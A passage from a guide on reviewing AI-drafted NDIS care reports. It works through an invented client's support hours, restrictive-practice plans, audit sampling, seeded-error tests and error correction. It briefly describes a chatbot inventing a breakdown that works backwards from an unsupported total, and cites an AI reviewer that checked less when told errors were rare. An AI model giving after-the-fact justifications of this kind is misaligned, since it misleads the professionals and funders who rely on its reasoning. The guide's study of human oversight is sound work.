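Dana's therapist can confirm from her notes that Dana has fallen twice, but she can't confirm from any note or recording that Dana should have 15 hours of support a week. Even if someone had said "fifteen hours" during the visit, the transcript would prove only that they said it. A recommendation depends on professional judgement and on the criteria of whoever will act on it, such as a funder, a court or a regulator.

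Two people can therefore agree on the facts but disagree about what support to provide. Sprintlaw, an Australian law firm, describes a case in which a child's family wanted the NDIS to pay for 27 hours of behavioural therapy a week, while the NDIA argued for 12. A more accurate transcript would not have resolved their disagreement over how many hours to fund.

The professional also doesn't make the final decision. A tribunal ordered the NDIA to fund an assessment by a health practitioner, whose proposed number of weekday support hours would then go into a boy's plan. In *National Disability Insurance Agency v IHY25 (by next friend IHZ25)*, Federal Court judge Banks-Smith (2025) set that order aside because the tribunal had handed its own decision to the practitioner. Both sides had agreed that the appeal should succeed, so nobody argued against it. A decision-maker can still accept a therapist's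 figure after considering it, but needs the reasons for the figure to do so.

### Writing the recommendation before opening the draft

The therapist should write down her recommendation and her main reasons before she opens the AI draft. Half a page is usually enough. For each support, she notes how much Dana needs, which findings point to it, what Dana thinks of it and what would change her mind. Experiments suggest that writing down a judgment first reduces over-reliance on AI but doesn't remove it, so she still has to check the draft.

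She should save a dated copy, because after reading a fluent draft she may not be able to tell which ideas were hers. She also needs to remember what she typed into the tool, because a draft that repeats a recommendation from her instruction is not a second opinion. Comparing her copy with the draft can still show whether the tool changed her meaning, for example from "someone in the room" to "hands-on assistance".

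Next, she compares the two versions. The draft may add a recommendation, leave one out or change the amount of support. It may also give a different reason for the same support, which is easy to miss because the recommendations match. For example, a therapist might suggest a grab rail because Dana slipped getting out of the shower, but the draft might justify it with "poor balance", which nobody has assessed.

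She settles each difference on the evidence and records why, for example, "The draft adds overnight checks. I rejected them because there have been no night-time incidents and Dana doesn't want them." She shouldn't prefer her own version just because she wrote it first. If the draft contains a good idea, she can check her notes for support and then ask Dana about it. If she can't explain why she prefers one version, she probably needs more information before she signs.

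A therapist could cheat by opening the draft first and copying its recommendation into her "before" notes. An employer could have the software hold back the draft until she saves her own version, but a tired therapist could still type "support needed" just to unlock it. Supervisors would have to read some of these notes to know whether staff are using them properly.

### Testing each recommendation

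Each recommendation should follow from findings in the report, because a funder can't see reasons the therapist hasn't written down. If the report's only finding about safety is that Dana left the stove on, it gives no reason for help with showering. The therapist may have a good reason, but she has to add it.

The recommendation also has to meet the legal criteria. For the NDIS, the Queensland Law Handbook (2025) sets out the main ones from section 34 of the NDIS Act. The support must:

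- address a need that arises from the person's qualifying impairment
- help them pursue their goals
- help them take part in social and economic life
- be value for money
- be effective and beneficial, or likely to be, given current good practice
- take account of what families, carers and the community can reasonably provide.

The support must also be an "NDIS support", meaning one that the scheme's rules allow it to fund. A support has to meet every criterion, so a therapist can prove that it would help and still not get it funded.

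The NDIA's *Reasonable and Necessary Supports* (2026) gives the example of Elias, who asks for a particular shower commode. One alternative is $5,000 cheaper but doesn't support his back well enough. Another is $1,000 cheaper, and the NDIA funds it after his occupational therapist confirms to the planner that it would meet his needs. A report that compared all three would have saved the planner from having to contact the therapist. An AI draft that describes only the benefits of the requested commode doesn't address the funder's main question, which is whether a cheaper one would meet his needs.

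When criteria change, a language model or an old template may still reflect the previous ones. *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026), by the disability rights organisation PWDA, explains that from 1 February 2027 the NDIA must also consider the scheme's sustainability, equity between participants and the circumstances of people with similar needs. Since 1 October 2026, the NDIA has also been phasing in a 50% cut to most budget allocations for social and community participation as it reassesses or replaces plans. Funding for this support could therefore fall even if a therapist gives excellent reasons for it.

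Finally, the therapist compares the recommendation with what the participant wants. Under the principles in the NDIA guideline, people should have support to make their own choices, including taking reasonable risks to pursue their goals. A professional can recommend something the participant opposes, but she has to explain why the risk justifies it and what alternatives she offered.

### Working out Dana's hours

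The therapist's original notes don't contain enough information to calculate the hours. Suppose she phones Dana about the falls, then visits again to watch her cook dinner, shop and do her laundry. Dana says both falls happened during the day, one as she stepped out of the shower and the other as she carried washing down the steps to a shared laundry. She wants someone in the kitchen because she worries about forgetting the stove. Her sister cooks with her on Sundays, and Dana buys takeaway on Saturdays.

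| Task | What the therapist saw or learned | Support | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | Dana cooked safely in an hour, with one reminder about the stove | Someone in the room on five evenings | 5 |
| Shopping | The trip took 90 minutes, and Dana lost track of her list twice | Someone with her once a week | 1.5 |
| Laundry | Dana managed everything except carrying the basket on the steps | Someone to carry it once a week | 0.5 |
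| Showering | Dana slipped while stepping out | A grab rail and non-slip mat | 0 |
| Breakfast and lunch | Dana makes these without the stove | None | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

The draft's 15 hours are eight more than this, or 416 more a year, and nothing in the therapist's findings accounts for them.

Another therapist might reasonably recommend 9.5 hours instead of seven, allowing 90 minutes for each dinner so that Dana has company while she cleans up. A funder could see exactly where the two therapists differ and ask whether Dana needs anyone there for the washing-up, but couldn't do that with a recommendation of 15 hours and no breakdown.

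Asking the chatbot to explain its 15 hours wouldn't help. It could easily answer that Dana needs two hours each weekday and two and a half hours on each weekend day, which adds up to 15, but it would have worked backwards from the total. In a real derivation, the therapist starts with tasks that someone has seen or asked about, and she doesn't know the total until she adds up the time they take.

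She also has to compare the seven hours she recommends with cheaper options. A device that turns the stove off automatically might make some of the dinner visits unnecessary. The NDIA sometimes funds a trial of new equipment, so the report could recommend seven hours for now and a review after a trial. If Dana then needed company on only two evenings, the total would fall to four hours.

Dana's view could also change the figure. "I can cook if someone's in the room" doesn't mean she wants a support worker in her kitchen five nights a week. If she would rather have three visits and eat something cold on the other two evenings, the total is five hours.

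The overnight checks are harder to defend than the 15 hours. The draft doesn't give their number, timing or purpose, neither fall happened at night, and Dana has said she doesn't want anyone there. If the therapist is worried about Dana falling while alone, she could ask about an alarm that Dana wears and controls. It would be useful at any time of day, including when Dana steps out of the shower.

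### Behaviour support plans with restrictive practices

An unsupported recommendation for 15 hours may waste money or bring unwanted visitors, but an unsupported restriction in a behaviour support plan can take away someone's freedom. The NDIS Commission's *National Disability Insurance Scheme (Restrictive Practices and Behaviour Support) Rules 2018* (2018) regulate five kinds of restrictive practice: seclusion, physical restraint, mechanical restraint (using a device), chemical restraint (using medication) and environmental restraint (limiting access to places, objects or activities).

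Only a practitioner whom the Commission considers suitable may develop a plan that includes a restriction. Consultation must include the service that may use the restriction, and the provider must explain the proposal in a form that the participant and their family or carers can understand. The provider must also consider earlier assessments and take reasonable steps to change the participant's surroundings to remove the need for the restriction.

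A comprehensive plan also requires a functional behavioural assessment to find the purpose of the behaviour and its triggers. Suppose Theo, who lives in a group home, has burned his hand twice while using the stove, and an AI draft recommends locking the kitchen from 8pm to 7am. That would shut him and his housemates out for 77 hours a week.

The draft can contain the right phrase for every legal condition without any evidence behind it.

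| Condition in the rules | What the draft might contain | What the practitioner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Last resort, after other strategies | "Other strategies have been unsuccessful" | Which strategies staff tried, when, and what happened |
| Least restrictive response | "This is the least restrictive option" | Why cutting power to the stove alone would not keep Theo safe |
| In proportion to the risk | "There is a high risk of serious injury" | How badly Theo burned himself and how often he uses the stove safely |
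| Shortest possible time | "Staff will lock the kitchen overnight" | The times of both incidents, and when staff will try without the lock |

Both burns in the incident records happened between 9pm and 10pm. Staff serve dinner at 5pm, and when the practitioner asks Theo about the burns, he says he was hungry. A later dinner or some food left outside the kitchen might solve the problem. Cutting power to the stove would restrict him much less than a locked door, but it would still limit his access to an object, so it would probably count as environmental restraint and need the same justification.

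The deadlines could tempt people to rely on the draft. The NDIS Commission's *Rules for Specialist behaviour support providers and NDIS behaviour support practitioners* give a provider one month to develop an interim plan and six months for a comprehensive one. The functional assessment is compulsory only for the comprehensive plan, so an interim plan can include a restriction before anyone has properly studied why the behaviour happens. Consultation is still compulsory, as is any authorisation the state or territory requires.

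The NDIS Commission's position statement on AI lists automated decision-making without clinical judgement as a risk. For a restrictive practice, the practitioner should complete the assessment and consultation, then write down her own conclusion, and only then open a draft. If she can't fill in the right-hand column of the table, the restriction shouldn't go in the plan, however well the draft describes it.

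### Whether AI should propose recommendations at all

Some people would let AI write up only conclusions the professional has already reached. This limit fits the permission in Butler, which covered observations and assessments the practitioner had made personally. It also prevents the draft from influencing a professional who hasn't made up her mind.

Another reason for this limit is that AI may recommend what is typical. At the summit Barrett reports on, a panellist feared that AI-generated recommendations for NDIS plans would "average towards the mean". Barrett adds that a model trained on past decisions can't distinguish an absent need from an unmet one. If a remote town has never had enough support workers, its residents' past funding will be low, and the model may treat that as evidence that they need less. These concerns are about the NDIA's planning system, but a chatbot that suggests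 a typical number of hours to a therapist could have a similar effect.

Other people value AI for suggesting options that a professional may overlook. An occupational therapist would probably think of a stove cut-off, but a social worker might not. But these suggestions are most useful outside the professional's own specialty, where she is least able to judge them.

There is little evidence of this benefit in care work. The dermatology physicians who saw a language model's answers corrected far more mistakes than they introduced, but their questions had known right answers, and nobody can mark a support plan that way. The four South Korean social workers said their scribe picked up information they had missed, which is different from suggesting a support they hadn't considered. At Barrett's summit, the main argument for AI was that it would relieve staff of paperwork and give them more time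 with participants.

A reasonable compromise is to let AI suggest options, but not amounts, after the professional has committed to her own view. If the therapist asks what else could make it safer for Dana to step out of the shower, the tool may produce ten ideas, and she can reject nine of them in a minute. If she asks how many hours Dana needs, it produces a number that she can't check without doing the whole calculation herself. For restrictive practices, the tool could suggest less restrictive alternatives but never a restriction, because a poor restriction that the practitioner fails to catch could leave someone locked out of their own kitchen, while a poor alternative wastes a little of her time.

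### Whether writing is part of the judgement

People who want to limit AI drafting often argue, as BASW does, that writing is part of how professionals think. For example, a therapist who has to write down why Dana needs someone there at night may discover that she can't give a reason.

BASW's view is an informed opinion, not a measured result. Experiments in schools have generally found that writing about a subject helps students learn it, but the average gain is modest and may not carry over to professionals writing funding reports. Butler is also consistent with the argument, since the people who wrote the AI-assisted reports couldn't explain some of their conclusions. But they had little contact with the participant, so they might have struggled just as much to explain reports they had written without AI.

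A better test would ask some professionals to write an assessment and others to edit an AI-drafted one for the same case, then a month later question both groups about their reasons. There seems to be no published study of this kind in care services.

Even if the argument is right, it applies more to some parts of a report than to others. Typing Dana's address and medical history probably does little for the therapist's judgement. The therapist may also do some of her best thinking in the car or while talking with her supervisor. The sentences she most needs to write herself are those that connect the findings to the recommendation, and in Dana's case they would fit on the half page the therapist writes before opening the draft. AI could then draft much of the rest without taking over that reasoning.

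### What a funder can ask the author

The NDIA's *Guide* (2025), an internal document on therapy supports, tells planners what to do when they doubt a recommendation, for example because the hours are higher than they expected or conflict with other information. They have to review the reports and their conversation with the participant, speak to the professional who wrote the recommendation and get advice from their team leader. If they still depart from the recommendation, they must record their reasons and the cheaper or alternative supports they considered.

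The phone call is the planner's best chance to find out whether anyone reasoned their way to the recommendation. "Did you use AI?" is a poor question for this purpose, because a careful author may answer yes and a careless one may have copied last year's report by hand. Better questions would be:

- Which tasks make up the hours, and how long does each take?
- Which of those tasks did you see yourself?
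- What would the figure be if her sister stopped coming on Sundays?
- What else did you consider, and why did you reject it?
- Which of your findings counts most against this recommendation?
- What does the participant disagree with?

The question about the sister is especially useful because the answer probably isn't in the report. Dana's therapist can work it out in seconds, since a sixth dinner adds an hour and brings the total to eight. An author who signed a generated total has no calculation of their own to update.

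Planners should ask these questions in conversation if they can, since an author could paste an emailed list into a chatbot and send back plausible answers. They should also let the author look at her notes, because someone who has written 30 reports since March may have known the details of Dana's laundry and forgotten them. If she still can't answer, the planner should give her a chance to supply the missing reasons before refusing the support. Otherwise Dana goes without it because her therapist wrote a poor report.

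These calls may matter less as NDIS planning changes. Participants have largely relied on health professionals' reports to request funding, according to SBS's *Minister urged to 'come clean' on NDIS changes*. Between April 2027 and the end of 2030, they will move to a system in which an NDIS assessor interviews them and the assessment helps set their budget. The Department of Health's *NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026* (2026) provides for rules on what information an assessor must and must not consider, so it isn't yet clear how much a therapist's report will count. PWDA expects participants to receive a report explaining how the NDIA decided their budget. Dana could then ask the NDIA how it reached the budget, and what the budget would be if her sister stopped coming on Sundays.

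## Testing whether reviews work and correcting errors that get through

A planner can phone Dana's therapist to check whether one report is accurate. The therapist's employer needs to know how many serious errors its reviewers miss. Its staff might sign 500 AI-drafted documents a year, so it can't find this out by phoning about each one.

### What a sign-off log shows

The easiest evidence of review to collect is a ticked box marked "I have checked this document against the source record", with a log of who ticked it and when. A therapist who spent an hour checking and one who read nothing leave identical entries. If the software won't file a document until someone ticks the box, the log will show full compliance whether or not staff check the documents.

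*Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes "read and sign" binders that screening officers at US airports signed to confirm they had read a change in procedure. Nine of the ten airports GAO contacted used them. Officers told GAO that the binders did not ensure they understood how to carry out the change.

A declaration still has some use because it reminds people what they are vouching for, and investigators can use the log to see whom to ask and which version that person signed. But an employer that wants to know whether reviews work needs a measure that could show reviews are missing errors.

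| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent re-check of a random sample | Errors in real signed documents | Rare errors, unless the sample is large | Choosing tidy files, or warning staff in advance |
| Seeded errors in test documents | Which mistakes reviewers can catch | How they check on an ordinary day | Sharing the answers, or flagging everything |
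| Time spent against length | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the text | Whether a long review was careful | Leaving the document open |
| Edit rate over time | A change in someone's habits | Whether the edits corrected anything | Making trivial edits |
| Asking authors to explain sentences | Whether they know the reasons | What the document leaves out | Rehearsing, or inventing a reason afterwards |

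### Re-checking a random sample

Re-checking signed documents is the most direct measure because it covers work done under real pressure, but a sample may contain few serious errors. Physicians at UC Davis reported a potentially serious error in 5.3% of the AI drafts they rated. At that rate, about 27 of 500 drafts would contain one. If reviewers corrected none of these errors, an auditor who re-checked 60 of the 500 after sign-off and missed nothing would find, on average, about three drafts with such an error.

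| Serious errors that reviewers catch | Documents signed with an error | Chance that the audit finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 3% |
| 70% | 8 | 36% |
| 95% | 1 or 2 | 88% or 77% |

A team that lets eight serious errors through would therefore pass more than one audit in three.

If 5% of all signed documents had a serious error, the chance of drawing 60 clean ones would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%. A clean audit of 60 is reasonable evidence that the true rate is below about 5%, but not that it is much lower. Dividing three by the number of clean documents gives approximately the same upper limit. Since the drafts had an error rate of 5.3% before review, the audit only just rules out the possibility that reviewers are catching nothing.

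Getting the limit down to 1% would require auditing about 300 documents without finding an error, which is 150 hours of work at half an hour each. Most services would do better to audit a smaller number every month, add up the results, and sample a larger share of funding reports than of progress notes.

The auditor should pick the documents at random after sign-off and read the source record before the signed version. An auditor who reads the signed version first can anchor on the text, just as the author did. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, sometimes hides the first firearms examiner's conclusions from the second. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that in eight of 40 such cases the two examiners disagreed at first and had to talk it through.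 Some of those disagreements might not have come up if the second examiner had seen the first one's conclusions.

An employer might also use AI as a second auditor. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An AI auditor that could compare a care report with a transcript might do better on omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so it's unclear how much time people would waste checking them.

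### What seeded errors can measure

Adding errors to test documents is a much quicker way to estimate the share that reviewers catch. A trainer can add 20 serious errors to a set of documents in an afternoon, whereas an auditor would have to check about 380 drafts to find that many.

The estimate is still rough. If a reviewer finds 14 of the 20 errors, the score is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85% (by Wilson's method, which is standard for small samples). At those rates, between 4 and 14 of the 27 flawed drafts would get through. A colleague who finds 17 errors may be no better. If ten reviewers together find 140 of 200, the interval narrows to 63% to 76%, though it should be a little wider because they all read the same documents. The test is therefore useful for judging a team or a procedure, but a poor basis for ranking individuals.

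Some of the test documents should contain no errors, because someone who queries every sentence will find all 20. The trainer also has to decide in advance how to score "I'm not sure", because that choice affects how good the results look. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports no false matches and no false exclusions in 51 mock cases in Houston, but examiners called 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer "inconclusive". The laboratory counted these as satisfactory, partly because it had deliberately included poor-quality bullets. That may be fair, but an employer that read only "no errors" would overestimate how well the examiners did. In a care report, "query this with the author" could reasonably count as a catch, as long as the trainer also counts the needless queries.

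### Lessons from airport screening

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Their X-ray machines add images of guns and bombs to pictures of real bags, then show the officer a message that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport spotted 88% of these images.

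But when 51 officers rated a sample of the images, they found a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, in 34% of them. The figure was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray. Officers can therefore score well partly by learning what fakes look like. Reviewers could do the same if test reports contained absurd errors, such as an 80-year-old man attending primary school.

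Undercover tests of US checkpoints gave much worse results. ABC News reported that officers failed 67 of 70 tests in an investigation that became public in 2015, and Fortune (2017) later reported a failure rate of about 80%. These figures aren't comparable with the European score because the undercover teams worked in a different country and were trying to get past the whole checkpoint, including the scanners and pat-downs. Still, the failures suggest that good results on planted images are weak evidence that the whole system works.

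Who runs the test also matters. The US agency had local staff run covert tests at its airports, then hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. GAO reported that officers did worse in the contractor's tests. Agency officials suspected that local tests weren't staying secret, and one small airport had trouble finding testers its officers wouldn't recognise. A team leader who writes the seeded errors, runs the test and reports the score has a similar problem keeping the test secret, and also has a reason to want a high score.

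Tests can also stop without anyone noticing. In 2013, nearly 14% of US airports submitted no results from their planted images. One cause was that the agency had switched the images off on new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the software. It had no process for checking that every airport had reported. GAO later noted that the agency issued new procedures for collecting the data in October 2016. A care provider could easily let its tests lapse in the same way when it changes scribes, which is when it most needs the results.

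### Whether seeding makes people more careful

Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss errors partly because errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the original finding that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 publications on the subject. When targets were rarer, people became less ready to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. Professionals were not reliably less affected than novices.

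Planting targets can partly offset people's tendency to miss rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, adding planted letters raised detection of the others from 68.0% to 75.6%. But in another, students got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. An employer that plants only wrong doses in draft records may train staff to check doses without making them any better at noticing that a fall was left out.

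I would not count on a large benefit in care work.

 

A quarter of the searches in the experimental sessions were planted, far more than any employer could manage. Finding a letter is also much simpler than reading a report. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan.

It may also help to tell reviewers how often drafts are wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up figures to check a draft. About 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When told that only 3% did, the AI made about seven fewer lookups on average. People may respond differently, but a manager who tells reviewers that the new scribe "hardly ever makes mistakes" risks making them check less.

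### Time, edits and explanations

Software can compare a document's length with the time someone had it open. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimated that reading 44,589 words of AI notes would take 3.1 hours, or about 240 words a minute. At that speed, a 3,000-word report takes over 12 minutes to read, not counting the time needed to check it against the source record. If someone signs it after 90 seconds, a manager should ask why, though the person may have read a printed copy.

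The same study shows that an edit rate is more informative if it separates additions from deletions. Clinicians added a median of 50 words to each note and deleted none, a pattern that a single percentage would hide. They may have been filling in omissions or adding examination findings they had never said aloud.

Edit rates can also fall because people change how they use the tool. Guo and colleagues found that some clinicians use AI only for the sections they consider reliable, which could lower their edit rates even if they read just as carefully as before.

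A log of the serious errors that reviewers find would help interpret these figures. Taylor and colleagues report that physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the study's error form. At a rate of 5.3%, a reviewer who checks 60 drafts should find about three serious errors. If she has logged none while colleagues with similar work have each logged three or four, her drafts may by chance have contained none, or she may be missing them. Managers shouldn't set a target for the number of errors logged, because staff would soon fill the log with trivial ones.

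Asking authors to explain sentences from their reports is the test closest to what a tribunal would do. A supervisor might choose three sentences from a recent report, at least one of them a recommendation, and ask the author to explain them using her notes. If she has a reason for writing "unable", for example, she can give it in a minute. The supervisor should also ask what she decided to leave out. A confident author can still make up a reason on the spot, so the supervisor has to look at the evidence she points to.

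### Testing people fairly

Care providers should not put seeded errors into live records, because a support worker could give the wrong dose, or another system could copy the error, before the trainer reveals the test. Houston's forensic lab invents whole cases instead of altering real ones, and keeps the fake DNA profiles and fingerprints out of national databases. A care provider should use fictional people in a separate training copy of its records system.

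It is difficult to test an occupational therapist's reviews in secret, because she knows whom she has visited and would recognise a fictional client at once. Her employer would have to give her a recording and notes from an acted visit, and she would know it was a test. Houston's analysts, by contrast, never meet the suspects. They recognised only 51 of the 901 mock cases they completed, from clues such as handwriting too neat to be a police officer's.

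People probably check more carefully when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones. A score from a declared test is therefore better evidence of what reviewers can do than of what they usually do. Running the test during a normal working day, with the usual time limit, would make it more realistic.

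Staff should know that tests happen, what the employer will do with the results and who will see them. At the Houston laboratory, a separate quality team runs the programme. Analysts get a coffee-shop gift card for spotting a mock case and pay a dollar for a wrong guess. The laboratory aims for mock cases equal to 5% of its caseload. At that rate, a care provider that produces 500 documents a year would need 25 test documents. The laboratory estimates that a programme of its size needs at least two full-time staff, so a small care provider might share test documents with other providers.

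When reviewers do badly, the employer should look at their workload before blaming them. It could give the same team two similar sets of documents, allowing 30 minutes per document for one set and 10 for the other. If they find 17 of 20 errors with 30 minutes and 11 with 10, telling them to concentrate won't help much. European airport officers who miss the required score have to retrain and pass a test before they go back to screening. Retraining makes sense for reviewers who don't know what to look for, but it won't fix a lack of time.

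### How one error reaches later documents

AI tools increasingly read records that other AI tools helped to write. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (November 2026), Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci tested what happens to a doubtful statement in such a record. They took old US hospital records for 300 admissions and had an AI model rewrite one passage in each. The model then wrote a second version that added, as a possibility nobody had ruled out, a diagnosis the researchers' search had not found in the record. Another model summarised both versions.

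The added diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of the summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Across the other five models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. When the diagnosis reappeared, the models nearly always presented it as possible rather than as confirmed.

The usual quality scores didn't detectably change. A summary can be accurate and well organised overall and still contain one diagnosis that nobody made. It would also pass a check against the record, because the record contains that diagnosis. The researchers had told the models to write only from the notes and to preserve any uncertainty. The models arguably followed these instructions, but the mistake was already in the notes.

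A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported, so some of the diagnoses planted as errors were reasonable suggestions. Seven of those 14 had spread, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers chose half the pairs because the diagnosis had spread, so these figures don't estimate how often harm would occur.

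Liu and colleagues also found that adding AI summaries to a record made later summaries slightly worse. When the added text made up half the record, an AI judge rated the new summaries 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a five-point scale, if that text was AI summaries than if it was snippets copied from human notes. This difference is only about half the normal variation between two runs of the same model. Rewording human notes with AI had almost no effect, so the problem seems to have been the content of the AI summaries rather than their style. Where possible, someone drafting a new report should give the tool the original notes instead of last year's AI summary.

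The AI text was artificial, and the study covered only one round of copying, in hospital records. Nobody knows the equivalent rate for care records.

### Correcting an error that someone has signed

Suppose Dana's therapist had signed the original draft, and in June a support worker notices the line about Dana being unable to prepare meals.

The therapist first issues a corrected version of the record, with the date, her name, what she changed and why, and marks the old version as superseded. The old version should stay visible to people who need it, because the funder may have used it to make a decision that someone may later have to explain. Overwriting the file would remove the error and also the evidence that anyone had seen it. If the old version contains something damaging, the provider can restrict access to it.

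In *When AI Starts Writing the Record*, Hall (2026) argues that a record should show when staff used AI, what it produced, who reviewed it and what changed. Hall is a consultant promoting his own framework, but that history would save the therapist a lot of time.

She then traces the copies. The report went to the funder, and the support provider may have copied "unable to prepare meals" into Dana's care plan. Searching for that phrase will find exact copies, but a later AI draft may have changed it to "requires full assistance with cooking", so someone has to read the documents that used the report as a source. For each one, the therapist or the provider checks whether anyone made a decision based on it. If the funder approved overnight checks, the corrected report should come with an explanation that Dana doesn't want them and that neither fall happened at night, so that the funder doesn't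 have to work this out from the PDF.

Dana should hear about the error early, before the provider has finished investigating. The therapist can tell her what was wrong, who received the report and what is happening now. Dana may know of a copy that the therapist has missed. The therapist can also apologise, but "The AI got it wrong" would be a poor apology, since the therapist signed the report.

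Providers must report some errors to a regulator. Under the NDIS rules, serious injury, neglect and unauthorised restrictive practices are reportable incidents, but an incorrect sentence is not in itself reportable. Providers generally have 24 hours to notify the NDIS Commission, or five business days for an unauthorised restriction that caused no harm. In England, care providers registered with the Care Quality Commission have a duty of candour, which requires them to tell people about certain incidents that cause significant harm, and to apologise. Sending Dana's report to the wrong person could be a data breach. UK organisations must normally report a breach to the data protection regulator within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Australian organisations covered by the Privacy Act must notify the regulator and the people affected if serious harm is likely.

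Finally, the provider looks for the same error elsewhere and changes whatever let it through. The Victorian child protection department reviewed 796 other cases after the ChatGPT report. In Houston, after a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box requesting fingerprint tests on a mock drugs case, the laboratory added a third person to check for the tick. Having the software create the request automatically might have worked better, because a third person can also miss a box. In Dana's case, the provider could require a list of key facts before anyone opens a draft, then run another seeded test to see whether reviewers miss fewer omissions.

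### Legal rights to correction

Australian Privacy Principle 13, part of the federal Privacy Act, requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to correct personal information that is inaccurate, out of date, incomplete, irrelevant or misleading, given the purpose the organisation holds it for. This applies both when the person asks for a correction and when the organisation itself realises the information is wrong, so Dana doesn't have to wait for someone else to notice. The words "misleading" and "incomplete" cover the missing falls as well as the false claim about meals.

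The Act covers federal agencies such as the NDIA and private health services of any size. State bodies usually come under state law. An agency must respond within 30 days and a private organisation within a reasonable period, and neither can charge for the correction. If Dana asks, they must also take reasonable steps to pass the correction on to other organisations covered by the Act that received the information from them. If they refuse to correct it, they must generally give written reasons, and Dana can have them attach a statement that she considers the information wrong. She can also complain to the privacy regulator.

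Article 16 of the UK GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay, and incomplete data completed. The organisation normally has one month to respond, and can take up to two more for a complex request. Under Article 19, it must report the correction to everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must do so even if the person doesn't ask, which makes the UK rule somewhat stronger than the Australian one. People can also ask an organisation to restrict its use of the data while it checks the data's accuracy.

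Neither law lets someone change a professional opinion just because they disagree with it. If the therapist concludes that Dana needs company when she cooks, Dana may not be able to have that removed, though she can ask to have her disagreement recorded beside it. She has stronger grounds for correcting "Dana is unable to prepare meals", because the draft presented it as fact and the therapist's own notes contradict it.
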